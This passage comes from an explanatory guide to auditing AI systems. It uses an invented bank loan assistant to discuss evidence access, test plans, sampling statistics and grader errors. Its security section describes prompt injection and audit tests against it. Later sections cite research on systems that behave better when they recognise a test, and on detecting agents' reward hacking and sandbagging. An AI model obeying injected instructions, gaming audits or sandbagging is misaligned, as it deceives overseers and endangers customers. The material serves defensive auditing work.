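They reached 13 such dead ends, where working code depends on a model, list or setting that X left out. The code has 30 weights for how much a like, reply or other action counts, but all are zero by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere. The default settings reduce the score of a reply from someone the user doesn't follow to about 56% of its original value (0.75 × 0.75), but X may use different numbers. Auditors can use the code to find mechanisms worth investigating, but they need the live settings and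 records of what users saw to learn which ones matter.

Old code can also mislead auditors. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in code from 2023, but the 2025 timeline no longer uses that code. If they hadn't checked this, they would have mistaken the missing settings for gaps in the current system. Their audit doesn't cover a rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026.

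The bank's auditors should therefore ask for prompts, live settings and stored answers along with the code. They need the stored answers because running the model again may not reproduce the answer a customer received in March.

### How limited data misleads auditors

Incomplete records can make an unfair system look fair. Zaccour and colleagues studied this in simulated audits of two prediction models. One predicted reoffending from the records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the other predicted public health insurance coverage from 221,702 New York records. The researchers measured racial gaps in each model's predictions with a full set of audit data, then degraded the data and measured again.

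Cutting the sample by 70% left only 68% of the new estimates within the original margin of error. In one case, the true gap was 7 percentage points, yet in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, the model appeared to disadvantage the other group. A textbook calculation for a single random sample puts the risk of this error nearer 1%, so the paper's repeated resampling probably explains part of the higher figure.

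Small omissions also mattered when they affected only one group. The researchers deleted 1% of the values of the five most important variables, but only for the disadvantaged group. On average, 72% of estimates stayed within the original margin if the auditors had the model's predictions, and 25% if they had to rebuild the model. Many of these errors would not have changed an auditor's conclusion. Removing an important variable was more serious, because it could hide a large gap.

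Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, performed worst. Whenever the real data contained a gap, the synthetic data understated it, and data from one method consistently showed no gap. Totals with a little random noise added to protect individuals were much more reliable, particularly with more than 5,000 records. But auditors can use totals only for questions chosen in advance, and can't use them to investigate a cause.

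These experiments used models that make yes-or-no predictions, so the percentages don't carry over to a chatbot, but missing fields are a danger there too. If the bank removes the language field from its logs to protect privacy, its auditors can't easily calculate a failure rate for Polish.

### Answering objections to wide access

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Conversations contain private information, code and prompts may be trade secrets, and a stolen model or a list of security weaknesses could help an attacker. But companies don't have to refuse access completely, because they can control how auditors see the material.

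A developer can protect its trade secrets by giving auditors a secure room or a monitored laptop and having them sign confidentiality agreements. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", who read confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues write that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

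Supervised queries suit material that must not leave the company. The auditors write their tests on a mock copy, and the company runs them on the real system and returns the results. However, a recipient could reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of results, and the company may learn the auditors' questions and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that also hide the auditors' work from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version based on protected hardware, but only with small systems that were not in public use.

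The bank can redact logs of private conversations, within the legal limits on who may read them. It should replace names and account numbers with consistent codes so that auditors can still follow one customer across several conversations. Someone outside the product team should redact the logs and record what they removed. The auditors could then compare a few redacted conversations with the originals in the secure room.

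When a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid a bad finding by refusing access.

### An access list for the bank's assistant

Before the audit starts, the bank and its auditors should agree on a list like this:

- **Version numbers:** every version of the model and surrounding software in use during the period, with dates.
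- **Prompts:** the full instructions that the bank gives the model, including earlier versions.
- **Live settings:** the values actually in use, rather than the defaults in the code.
- **Source documents:** the Polish and English fee schedules and anything else the assistant consults, with the dates they were in force.
- **Tool permissions:** what the account tool can read or change, how it checks identity, and who can extend its powers.
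- **Change logs:** what changed, when, why, who approved it and which tests they ran first.
- **Conversations:** redacted records drawn at random, with the language, model version, documents retrieved and tool calls for each.
- **Known problems:** user reports, incidents, earlier audit findings and repairs.
- **Test access:** a separate copy of the assistant for large numbers of queries, and some ordinary customer accounts that get no special treatment.
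- **Refusals:** everything that the bank or its supplier declined to provide, with the reason, for inclusion in the audit report.

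## The tests an audit runs

Once auditors have access, they need a list of things to test. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide* of May 2026 covers 13 risk areas, from fairness and security to staff skills, across planning, development and operation. Galdon Clavell's *AI Auditing* (2023) is a more detailed checklist. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned it, but the views are the author's own.

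Most entries in both lists are questions about whether someone has done a particular task. For example, the Swiss Federal Audit Office asks whether developers have systematically tested the model on incorrect, incomplete or unexpected inputs. An auditor could answer yes after reading a two-year-old test report. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article written for auditors, pairs each check of documents and controls with a direct test of the system. The bank's auditors should do the same.

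Auditors don't have to test everything in equal depth. The Swiss Federal Audit Office lets them postpone low-risk areas if they record their reasons in the audit plan.

### Documents and change history

Auditors first need to know whether the documents describe the system that customers are using. Galdon Clavell asks for each component's name, version and date, a full version history, and a digital signature on the code package, which would reveal any later changes.

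The bank's auditors can pick five recent changes from the log and trace each one to its approval, its test results and the live system. They should then check the live prompt and settings against the log to find changes that nobody logged. A live setting with no approval counts as a failure. The auditors keep dated copies of everything they compare.

Documents can also contradict each other. In an example from the Swiss Federal Audit Office's guide, the planners of an invented recruitment tool require it to pre-select at least 90% of applications correctly. The model reaches 85% on test data, and the tool goes into use with an alarm set at 80%. The guide doesn't discuss the drop. The percentages may measure slightly different things, but an auditor who found them in real files should ask who accepted the lower figure and why.

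### Data origin and quality

At the bank, the auditors should start the data checks with the documents that the assistant consults. They should establish who maintains each document, when it came into force and whether it matches the official version. They should also compare the Polish and English fee schedules line by line and count any difference in the fee for the same loan as a failure.

A correct document can still reach the assistant late, so the auditors change one fee in the test copy of the schedule and time how long the assistant takes to quote the new one. They keep both versions of the schedule and a record of the timing. The assistant fails if it still quotes the old fee after the new fee's effective date.

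Text encoding, the way computers represent letters, is another possible weakness. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a training chapter that reproduces question cards from the PLOT4ai project, recommends checking whether a system that expects only basic English characters would notice when it receives others. If the bank's older records list a customer called Michał as "Michal", the account tool might fail to find him.

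### Accuracy on real tasks

The main accuracy test measures how often the assistant gives materially wrong answers to real customer questions. The auditors draw stored conversations at random, and people who know the loan rules mark each answer against the schedule in force at the time. The auditors keep the conversation, the documents the assistant retrieved, and each person's mark and the reason for it. The assistant fails the test if its rate of materially wrong answers is above the tolerance after the auditors allow for chance and marking errors.

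A random sample of conversations will include few unusual cases, so the auditors also need prepared questions with known answers. Galdon Clavell recommends including boundary values and extreme cases, such as a customer who repays on the last day of a fixed-rate period. These tests are targeted, so the auditors should exclude the results from the failure rate.

The checklist also covers false positives and false negatives, which can harm customers in different ways. If the assistant wrongly says that early repayment is free, the customer gets an unexpected bill. If it invents a fee, the customer may stay in an expensive loan to avoid it, and is unlikely to complain.

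Compact suggests rerunning old cases to see whether a system produces the same results. This works well for the article's example, an invented app that calculates credit scores, but the bank's assistant may word its answer differently each time, so the auditors should compare the fees, rates and deadlines it gives. They also need to load the documents that were in force at the time of the original case, or they will mistake a fee change for a fault.

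Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a benchmark on which models score almost perfectly is a poor measure of how rarely they fail. With 200,000 conversations a month, an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time would give 200 wrong answers, while one that is right 99.999% of the time would give two. Yet the weaker assistant would have a 61% chance of a perfect score on a 500-question test. The difference between the two hardly matters for faults the bank can tolerate 1% of the time, but it matters a great deal for faults the bank can't tolerate at all, such as showing a customer someone else's balance.

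### Results by subgroup

The auditors calculate a failure rate for each language, because a low overall rate can hide a high one in a language such as Polish. For example, they might find materially wrong answers in 0.9% of English conversations and 3% of Polish ones (invented figures).

Galdon Clavell suggests starting with the difference between two groups' rates and their ratio. Here the difference is 2.1 percentage points and the ratio is 3.3. The auditors should report both, along with the number of cases, because rates of 0.01% and 0.033% would also have a ratio of 3.3 but would be much less urgent. The auditors should also check whether the bank has quietly set a looser tolerance for one group.

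A random sample of 500 conversations would contain only about ten in Polish, so the auditors need to draw extra ones. First they should check that the language labels are right. *Auditing AI systems in practice* recommends comparing a sample with a known fact about the population, such as the proportion of women. If none of the 500 conversations were in Polish, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the labels or the sampling.

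### Stability under rewording and repetition

An assistant can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and tested 18 models on each question repeatedly.

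The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could solve every family when given four tries, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency.

These figures don't predict how the bank's loan assistant will perform. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes the set harder than everyday questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while the assistant deals mainly with text. The test also used single questions and no tools, whereas the assistant has long conversations and looks up accounts.

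The result is more useful for designing tests. It doesn't mean that 14% of the answers were wrong. A customer who asks once faces the single-try error rate, so the bank should compare that rate with its tolerance. Repetition helps auditors find intermittent faults. If the assistant misstates a fee one time in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the auditor asks ten times and each attempt is independent, that chance falls to 35%.

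The bank's auditors should therefore write each question in several ways, such as formally, with spelling mistakes, in Polish, or with an irrelevant detail about the customer's job. They should ask each version several times, each time in a new conversation, and keep all the answers. Galdon Clavell recommends setting a threshold for how far results may vary for the same or similar inputs. The bank could let the wording vary freely but treat any change in a fee, rate or deadline as a failure.

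An audit should also keep the easy questions the assistant already passes. In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues blame the shortage of reliability tests partly on researchers' habit of discarding benchmarks once models do well on them.

### Security and prompt injection

Both checklists cover attacks and manipulation in general, but neither mentions prompt injection, a particular risk for assistants that read documents and use tools. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a letter, a web page or the note on a bank transfer. A language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's message and any documents as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. It may therefore follow the hidden instructions, which the customer who uploaded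 the letter may never have noticed.

The bank can't count on the model to resist every time, so the account tool has to enforce the limits itself. It should take the customer's identity from the secure login, ignore any other identity that the model supplies, and return only that customer's records. The auditors can check this on a separate copy of the assistant, using invented customers:

1. They compare what the tool can do with what the bank has authorised. The Swiss Federal Audit Office asks whether organisations have defined and documented the scope of action of any AI that acts inside other systems. If the assistant only needs to read balances, the tool should have no power to change repayment dates.
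2. They log in as one invented customer and ask for another's balance, in both languages.
3. They put a harmless unauthorised request into a test document and see whether the assistant acts on it.
4. They send an unauthorised request directly to the tool, without going through the model. The tool should still refuse.
5. They confirm that customers can still see their own accounts, because a tool that refuses everything would pass the other tests.

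The auditors should judge the results by both the tool's log and the assistant's replies. The assistant might decline to reveal a balance that the tool has already sent it. That is still a failure, because the tool no longer controls access to the balance and the assistant might reveal it in response to a differently worded question. If the model makes an unauthorised request and the tool rejects it, the auditors have found a weakness in the model but no leak.

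Even if the model refuses a hundred times, the next attempt may succeed, especially if the attacker adapts. Testing the tool directly therefore gives stronger evidence than any number of refusals from the model, as long as the auditors also check the tool's code and permissions.

The bank may also want outside specialists to try to break in. *Auditing AI systems in practice* warns that arranging this, including the contract, the scope and a possible retest, can take weeks. It also recommends checking how the system's interfaces verify identity and making sure that commands don't contain passwords or other secrets.

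### Privacy

A system can be secure against attackers and still collect too much personal information or keep it for too long. To check for this, auditors can follow an invented customer's details from the conversation into the logs, the supplier's systems and the backups, then request deletion and look again after the deadline. They keep a map of every copy and a record of each deletion. The system fails the test if they find personal details in a place the bank didn't list, or if any remain after the deadline.

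Compact suggests examining about five to ten data-handling operations to confirm that encryption and masking work. That may be enough to find a missing protection, but not to show that a protection always works. Auditors should also check whether combinations of details could identify someone. The Swiss Federal Audit Office warns that linking data can make people identifiable again, which could happen with a redacted log that still contains a postcode, a loan amount and a date.

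Auditors need old records, but privacy rules limit how long an organisation can keep them. Galdon Clavell asks whether the organisation has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audits, taking into account the risks to the people in it. The bank could adopt a similar policy for conversations, and the auditors' copies also need a deletion date.

### Logs, human review and the off switch

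When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the bank must be able to explain it, correct it and, if necessary, stop the system. To test the logs, the auditors choose ten old answers and ask the technical team to identify the model version, prompt, documents and tool calls used to produce each one. If the team can't, the bank will struggle to investigate a customer's complaint.

Human review is harder to test. The Swiss Federal Audit Office asks whether staff assess an AI system's recommendations independently or simply accept them. If the bank's reviewers approve every answer, the assistant's answers may all be good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. The auditors can check by adding wrong answers to a test queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

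*Auditing AI systems in practice* recommends fallback plans and a procedure for triggering them. The auditors should test the written plan by watching the staff switch off the assistant, recording how long it takes and checking what customers see instead. They should then watch the staff restore the previous version. The staff fail this test if, for example, the old model returns with the new prompt, or if only one employee knows how to restore it. When the bank permanently retires a component, it also has to cancel the component's access, because an attacker could still get in through an old account tool with a working password.

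### How a test can mislead

A test with a bug can still produce a believable result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for such bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two small, freely available models. They had edited the benchmark questions, some in ways that should change a model's answer and some in ways that shouldn't, and measured how much the scores changed. They found five kinds of failure. The bank examples in the table are invented.

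| Failure | What happened in the study | How it could happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the test | On two benchmarks, changes to the answer labels had no effect on the questions that the scoring software used | Auditors change the language in a field that the assistant doesn't read, then report no difference between Polish and English |
| The software can't read the answers | A script understood only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and counted the rest as wrong | A script looks for "1.5%" and rejects the Polish form, "1,5%" |
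| The score measures the wrong thing | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but it meant that the model nearly always chose the more stereotyped sentence | One auditor enters 1 for "wrong" and another reads it as "right" |
| The margin of error is wrong | The software treated original and edited versions of the same questions as unrelated | Auditors ignore the pairing of Polish and English questions and misjudge whether a gap is due to chance |
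| One result has two meanings | Changing people's demographic details didn't alter a model's answers, but the model was doing little better than guessing | Two customers get equal treatment because the assistant gives everyone the same useless answer |

Scoring also failed in two other ways. One benchmark always listed the correct answer first, so a model with a slight preference for the first option could get an inflated score, and one early run scored a perfect 1.000. The researchers introduced the other bug while fixing an earlier one. Their new software considered only the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. Often neither of the two possible answers was among them, so the software defaulted to the more common label. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected individual outputs.

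This is one team's account of its own software, so it can't show how common such bugs are. The evidence on margins of error is weaker than the rest because the researchers had no direct comparison of results before and after the repair. Still, any of these bugs could easily occur in a bank's audit, and a reader of the final report couldn't spot it.

Li and colleagues propose that any script that extracts answers should be able to read at least 95% of them, and that a model should clearly beat guessing before anyone interprets changes in its score. They want each repair to the scoring software to come with a test that the old, faulty version fails. They also want auditors to publish a log of every bug, including the wrong figure that readers would have seen and how much the repair changed it.

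Before they mark any real conversations, the bank's auditors can also test the whole marking process on about 20 answers whose correct marks they already know. Half of these answers should be in Polish, and several should be wrong. If the process misses a wrong answer, the auditors fix the process and test it again before they trust its results.

### A test plan for the bank's assistant

This invented plan covers the assistant, its documents and the account tool, in Polish and English. It leaves out the supplier's training data.

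| Test | Cases | Evidence to keep | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking check | 20 answers with known marks | Expected and actual marks | A planted error gets through |
| Documents | Five logged changes, plus all live settings | Dated copies and approvals | A live setting that nobody approved |
| Data | Every fee in both schedules, plus one test change | Both schedules and the update time | The schedules disagree, or an expired fee remains in use |
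| Accuracy | Random conversations from the past three months, plus 50 prepared cases marked separately | Answers, retrieved documents, marks and reasons | More than 1% materially wrong in the random sample, allowing for chance |
| Subgroups | Extra random conversations in Polish | Counts and rates for each language | More than 1% materially wrong in Polish, allowing for chance |
| Stability | 30 questions, each in five wordings, with four tries per wording | All 600 answers | A fee, rate or deadline changes |
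| Security | Two invented customers, test documents and direct requests to the tool | Tool logs and replies | The tool releases another customer's data or takes an unauthorised action |
| Privacy | One invented customer's data, followed until deletion | Map of copies and deletion records | An unlisted copy, or data kept too long |
| Control | Ten old answers, 20 planted errors for reviewers, one shutdown and one rollback | Logs, reviewers' decisions and timings | An answer that nobody can trace, a missed error or a failed rollback |

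The marking check comes first because a fault there would make the later results unreliable. The auditors and the bank should also agree in advance how the bank will respond to each failure, which is another of the Swiss Federal Audit Office's questions. For instance, if the account tool releases another customer's data, the bank could disconnect it the same day and let the assistant answer general questions while the audit continues. If only the Polish answers fail, the bank could send Polish-speaking customers to a human adviser until the repair passes a retest.

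## How many cases to check, and which

The bank's test plan includes random conversations from the past three months, but doesn't give a number. The right number depends on what the auditors want to learn. To estimate how often the assistant gives materially wrong answers, they need a random sample. To find faults, they should look where they expect trouble, such as in long conversations or questions about a fee that changed last month.

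This second approach, targeted testing, usually finds more faults per hour of work but, like red-teaming, can't show how common they are. The bank also needs random sampling, which can estimate how common faults are but is likely to miss rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including it.

### What counts as a case

The population is the full set of cases that the result will apply to. For the bank, it might be every conversation last quarter in which the assistant answered a customer's question about a loan. That would be about 600,000 conversations (all the bank's figures here are invented). The population should include conversations that customers abandoned and exclude tests by staff.

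Whoever defines the population of tasks that auditors sample from can influence the result. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated audits in which companies described their own mix of tasks and auditors drew cases from it. Of 500 simulated systems, 421 had a true failure rate above the 5% allowed. These had a 0.2% chance of passing when the companies described the mix honestly, and a 46% chance when they tilted it towards easy tasks in whatever way helped them most.

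The bank's auditors can avoid this by drawing cases from stored conversations, which also helps if a system behaves better when it recognises a test. deVadoss simulated a system that failed 6% of the time in real use, but 60% less often when it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, it had a 74% chance of passing a 400-case audit with a 5% tolerance. With cases drawn from real use, the chance was 0.2%. These are calculations about invented systems, so they show only how large the problem could be.

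The auditors also have to choose the unit they sample, which could be an answer, a conversation or a customer. If 1% of conversations contain a wrong answer and failures are independent, a customer who has 12 conversations a year has an 11% chance of receiving at least one. The bank therefore has to specify the unit for its 1% tolerance, which in this case is conversations.

Answers from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, because one misunderstanding can make them all wrong. If auditors mark five answers from each conversation, and the results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so 300 answers contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to mark one answer per conversation.

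### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the auditors draw *n* conversations at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate were *e*, the probability of such a clean sample would be (1 − *e*)^*n*. Once that probability is 5% or less, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *e*. The sample size they need is therefore given by

(1 − *e*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

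An auditor needs 299 clean cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, or 2,995 for 0.1%. The number is approximately 3/*e*, where *e* is the error rate, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. The size of the population hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a bank with ten times as many conversations would still need about 299 cases for a 1% rate.

"95% confidence" here means that an assistant that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of producing 299 clean cases. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, because that also depends on what the auditors already knew about the assistant.

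No sample can show that a fault never happens. Even after 2,995 conversations without a fault, the true rate could be just under 0.1%, which is another reason to test the account tool directly.

The rule is easy to use, but it often flags good systems. An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time is well within the bank's tolerance, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure (0.995^299). In most audits, the bank would end up investigating an assistant that meets its standard.

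### Allowing some failures

A larger sample lets the auditors accept a few failures and still reach the same confidence. The method is to count the failures and find the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced so few. The system passes if that rate is within the tolerance. deVadoss uses this rule with a 5% tolerance and 97.5% confidence, and it allows up to 11 failures in 400 cases. For the bank's tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the options include:

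| Random cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 87% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | 98% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 82% | Over 99% |

In every row, an assistant that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing. Checking more cases makes the bank less likely to fail a good assistant. If the bank expects a true failure rate of about 0.2%, 1,049 cases are plenty, but if it expects 0.5%, it should probably check 1,941.

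The auditors must choose a row before they start marking. Suppose they plan for 299 cases, find one failure, and continue to 473, where the rule allows one failure if they chose that number at the start. Continuing gives an assistant that fails 1% of the time a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises that probability again.

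The same thing happens on a larger scale when a system fails an audit and is audited again. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 audits, in which about 30% of the versions submitted had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should not have passed. When the auditors accepted a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version at every audit, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the sequences. Halving the accepted risk with each successive audit cut this to 1%, but the auditors then passed only 21% of the acceptable versions.

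A third method, α-investing, gives auditors a risk budget that shrinks with each failed audit and grows with each pass. Auditors using it passed 92% of the acceptable versions, and only about 3% of all passes were mistakes, but 34% of the sequences included at least one mistaken pass. The method may suit a bank that can correct a wrong fee later, but it would be a poor choice for a system that could cause serious harm after a single mistaken pass.

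### Small groups

Suppose the assistant gives materially wrong answers in 20% of Polish conversations and 0.5% of the rest. Polish conversations are 2% of the total, so the overall failure rate is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%.

The assistant is within its 1% tolerance, although 800 of its 1,780 failures a month are in Polish.

A larger random sample can make an audit more likely to miss a high failure rate in a small group. In a calculation by deVadoss, a group that made up 1% of cases failed 15% of the time, the other cases failed 2% of the time, and the tolerance was 5%. An audit of 400 random cases passed the system 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 passed it almost every time, because it measured the overall failure rate, which was within the tolerance, more precisely.

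To claim a failure rate under 1% in Polish, the auditors need at least 299 Polish conversations without a failure. If 2% of all conversations are in Polish, they would have to draw about 14,950 at random to find that many. If the logs record the language, they can draw 299 at random from the Polish conversations alone.

deVadoss says that a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases requires checking 100 times as many cases as auditing the group itself, and applies the same scaling to audits that sample each group separately. But that multiplier applies only when auditors can't tell whether a case belongs to the group until they have drawn it. The bank knows which conversations are in Polish, so it can sample them directly, but it may not know its customers' ethnicity. Missing demographic data also limits New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools.

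Finding a serious problem takes far fewer cases than ruling one out. If 20% of Polish conversations fail, auditors who read 14 of them have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. But ten Polish conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Even a handful of cases from a small group is worth reading, as long as nobody takes the absence of failures in them as proof that the system works for that group.

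Auditors who sample a group separately have to weight the results before they combine them. Suppose 2% of all conversations are in Polish, and auditors find 60 failures in 300 Polish conversations and five in 1,000 others. Adding the two samples gives 65 failures in 1,300, or 5%, which is far too high because nearly a quarter of the combined sample is Polish. Weighting the Polish rate by 2% and the other rate by 98% gives an estimate of 0.89%.

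Each additional group checked is another chance to pass a bad system by luck. If the bank tests ten groups and wants to limit the total risk of error to 5%, it can allow 0.5% for each. The zero-failure rule then requires 528 clean cases per group instead of 299. The auditors should also name the groups in advance, since anyone who searches through hundreds of small groups afterwards will find some that look terrible by chance.

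For the quarterly audit, the bank might therefore draw 1,941 conversations at random, allowing up to 12 failures, and another 628 from the Polish conversations, allowing up to two. Marking them all would take about 214 hours at five minutes each. If the system fails in 20% of Polish conversations, the auditors will typically find the third failure after about 15 conversations. They can then stop marking the Polish sample, because it has already failed the test.

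### Choosing cases as the audit goes along

All these plans require the auditors to fix the sample size first and choose cases by chance. Many auditors would rather follow their suspicions. For example, after finding two wrong answers about early repayment, they look at more questions on that topic and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when auditors work this way, because someone who keeps checking the result will eventually get the one they are looking for.

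*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does allow it, called testing by betting. The auditor bets against a claim about the system, such as that it succeeds at least 90% of the time in every group above a certain size. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1, then repeatedly chooses a group, draws a random case from it, marks the answer and updates the score.

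To update the score, the auditor needs a specific alternative to bet on, such as a success rate of 70%. The auditor multiplies the score by the probability of the result under the alternative, divided by its probability under the claim:

- After a failure, the multiplier is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.
- After a success, it is 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78.

When the score reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim. Suppose the first seven results are success, failure, failure, success, success, failure, failure. The score goes to 0.78, 2.3, 7.0, 5.4, 4.2, 12.7 and then 38.1, so the auditor can stop after seven cases.

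With a threshold of 20, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. If the system succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the system does better, the auditor loses on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however they bet and whenever they quit.

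The choice of alternative also matters. With these numbers, the score tends to grow only if the group succeeds less than about 81% of the time, so the auditor would probably never prove that a group with an 85% success rate falls short of the required 90%. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed versions that adjust the alternative as results come in. Some also spread the bets over different starting points, so that searching in the wrong places doesn't use up all the auditor's winnings.

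The bank would test the claim of a 99% success rate against an alternative of, say, 80%. Each failure would then multiply the score by 20 and each success by 0.81. Two failures in the first 16 Polish conversations would be enough to reject the claim, and if the system fails in 20% of Polish conversations, the chance of that is about 86%. To include Polish, the bank would also have to set the minimum group size at 2% of conversations or lower. The paper's experiments used 5%, which would exclude it.

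Auditors can choose which group to check, but they still have to pick cases within it at random. If they write their own test questions, the results apply only to that mix of questions, and a group on which the system does poorly may be much rarer among real customers than in the test.

### What passing an adaptive test proves

A low score doesn't show that the system is sound, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second score, which tests the auditor's claim to have found a weak group after a set number of cases, such as 40. From then on, successes count against that claim, and the system passes when the second score reaches 20. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully do this before the set number of cases, because the auditor might still find a weak group.

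A pass means that, even after those 40 cases, the auditor was still betting against groups that met the standard. It is evidence about every sizeable group only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a weak group eventually, and that has been proved only as the number of cases grows without limit. An auditor who never thinks to check Polish could follow the rules of the test and pass the bank's assistant even if it falls short in that language.

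In the paper's first experiment, the researchers took 448 science questions and gave each type an invented success rate. The required rate was 85%, and in some versions the rate for chemistry questions was well below that. Auditing software that learned from earlier results found the weak group much more often than fixed strategies such as sampling evenly from every known group. The fixed strategies often passed faulty systems. No method reported a weak group when there wasn't one.

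The second experiment used real errors. An AI system had extracted 28 categories of information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category, and 11 categories were below the required 83%. The auditing software wasn't told which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate its checks on them. A third experiment, with bird photographs and invented success rates, gave similar results.

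Zhou and colleagues say that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 cases. In the science experiment, the audit took 15 to 25 cases when the auditor knew in advance exactly where the fault was, which real auditors rarely do. Software chose the cases in all three experiments, so the experiments don't show how well human auditors would do. For now, the bank could use betting for its targeted tests and keep a fixed random sample for the overall failure rate.

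### Correcting for marking errors

So far the calculations have assumed that every mark is right. In practice, the people or AI models that mark the answers (the graders) make two kinds of mistake. A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is *p*,

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

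Solving this for *p* gives

*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of the bank's conversations. The true failure rate is then about (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or 1.1%, so the flagged rate is nearly three times the true rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. If the true specificity were 97%, the same 3% would imply no failures at all, and if it were 99%, the failure rate would be 2.2%. To estimate a specificity of about 98% to within half a percentage point, the bank would need to test the grader on roughly 3,000 answers known to be acceptable. The 20-answer marking check in the test plan can expose a broken process, but it is far too small to estimate specificity this precisely.

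An uncorrected grader also makes the zero-failure rule useless. If the grader has 98% specificity, even a perfect assistant has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 cases without a flag. A person should check each flag before the auditors count it as a failure. This removes most of the false flags, but it doesn't catch the failures the grader misses, so with 90% sensitivity the auditors need 332 clean cases instead of 299.

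A grader that works well on one kind of material may do badly on another. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares AI judges on several sets of reward hacking examples, in which an AI system cheats to score well on a task. The four strongest judges were between 10.7 and 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sets that contain long records of agents using tools. The bank should measure its grader separately on Polish and on long conversations. If the grader is worse at Polish, a difference in flags between the two languages may come from the grader rather than the assistant.

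Auditors can't learn how many failures the grader missed by checking only the flagged conversations. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that no amount of labelling inside the selected set can put a useful limit on the number of failures outside it. Auditors therefore have to sample the rejected cases as well. The number of cases they need is roughly proportional to the size of the rejected pool divided by the number of misses they want to rule out.

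At the bank, a grader that flags 3% of a month's conversations leaves 194,000 unflagged. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1,000 of these contain a failure, the auditors need to read about 580 chosen at random and find no failures. To show that fewer than 100 do, they need to read about 5,800 and find none. This takes a lot of work, but if they read only the flagged conversations, the bank would not know what the grader had missed.

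### Why most alarms can be false

The grader above would flag 6,000 of the bank's conversations a month, but only about 2,000 of them would contain a real failure. It wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable answers, but acceptable answers are so common that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) studied AI models that audit other AI models. They repeated tests by METR, a non-profit evaluator, with five models, including GPT-5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra. They used records of AI agents' work that METR had collected and human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had told the agents to do most of the sandbagging, so the 80% figure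 may not apply to agents that sandbag unprompted.

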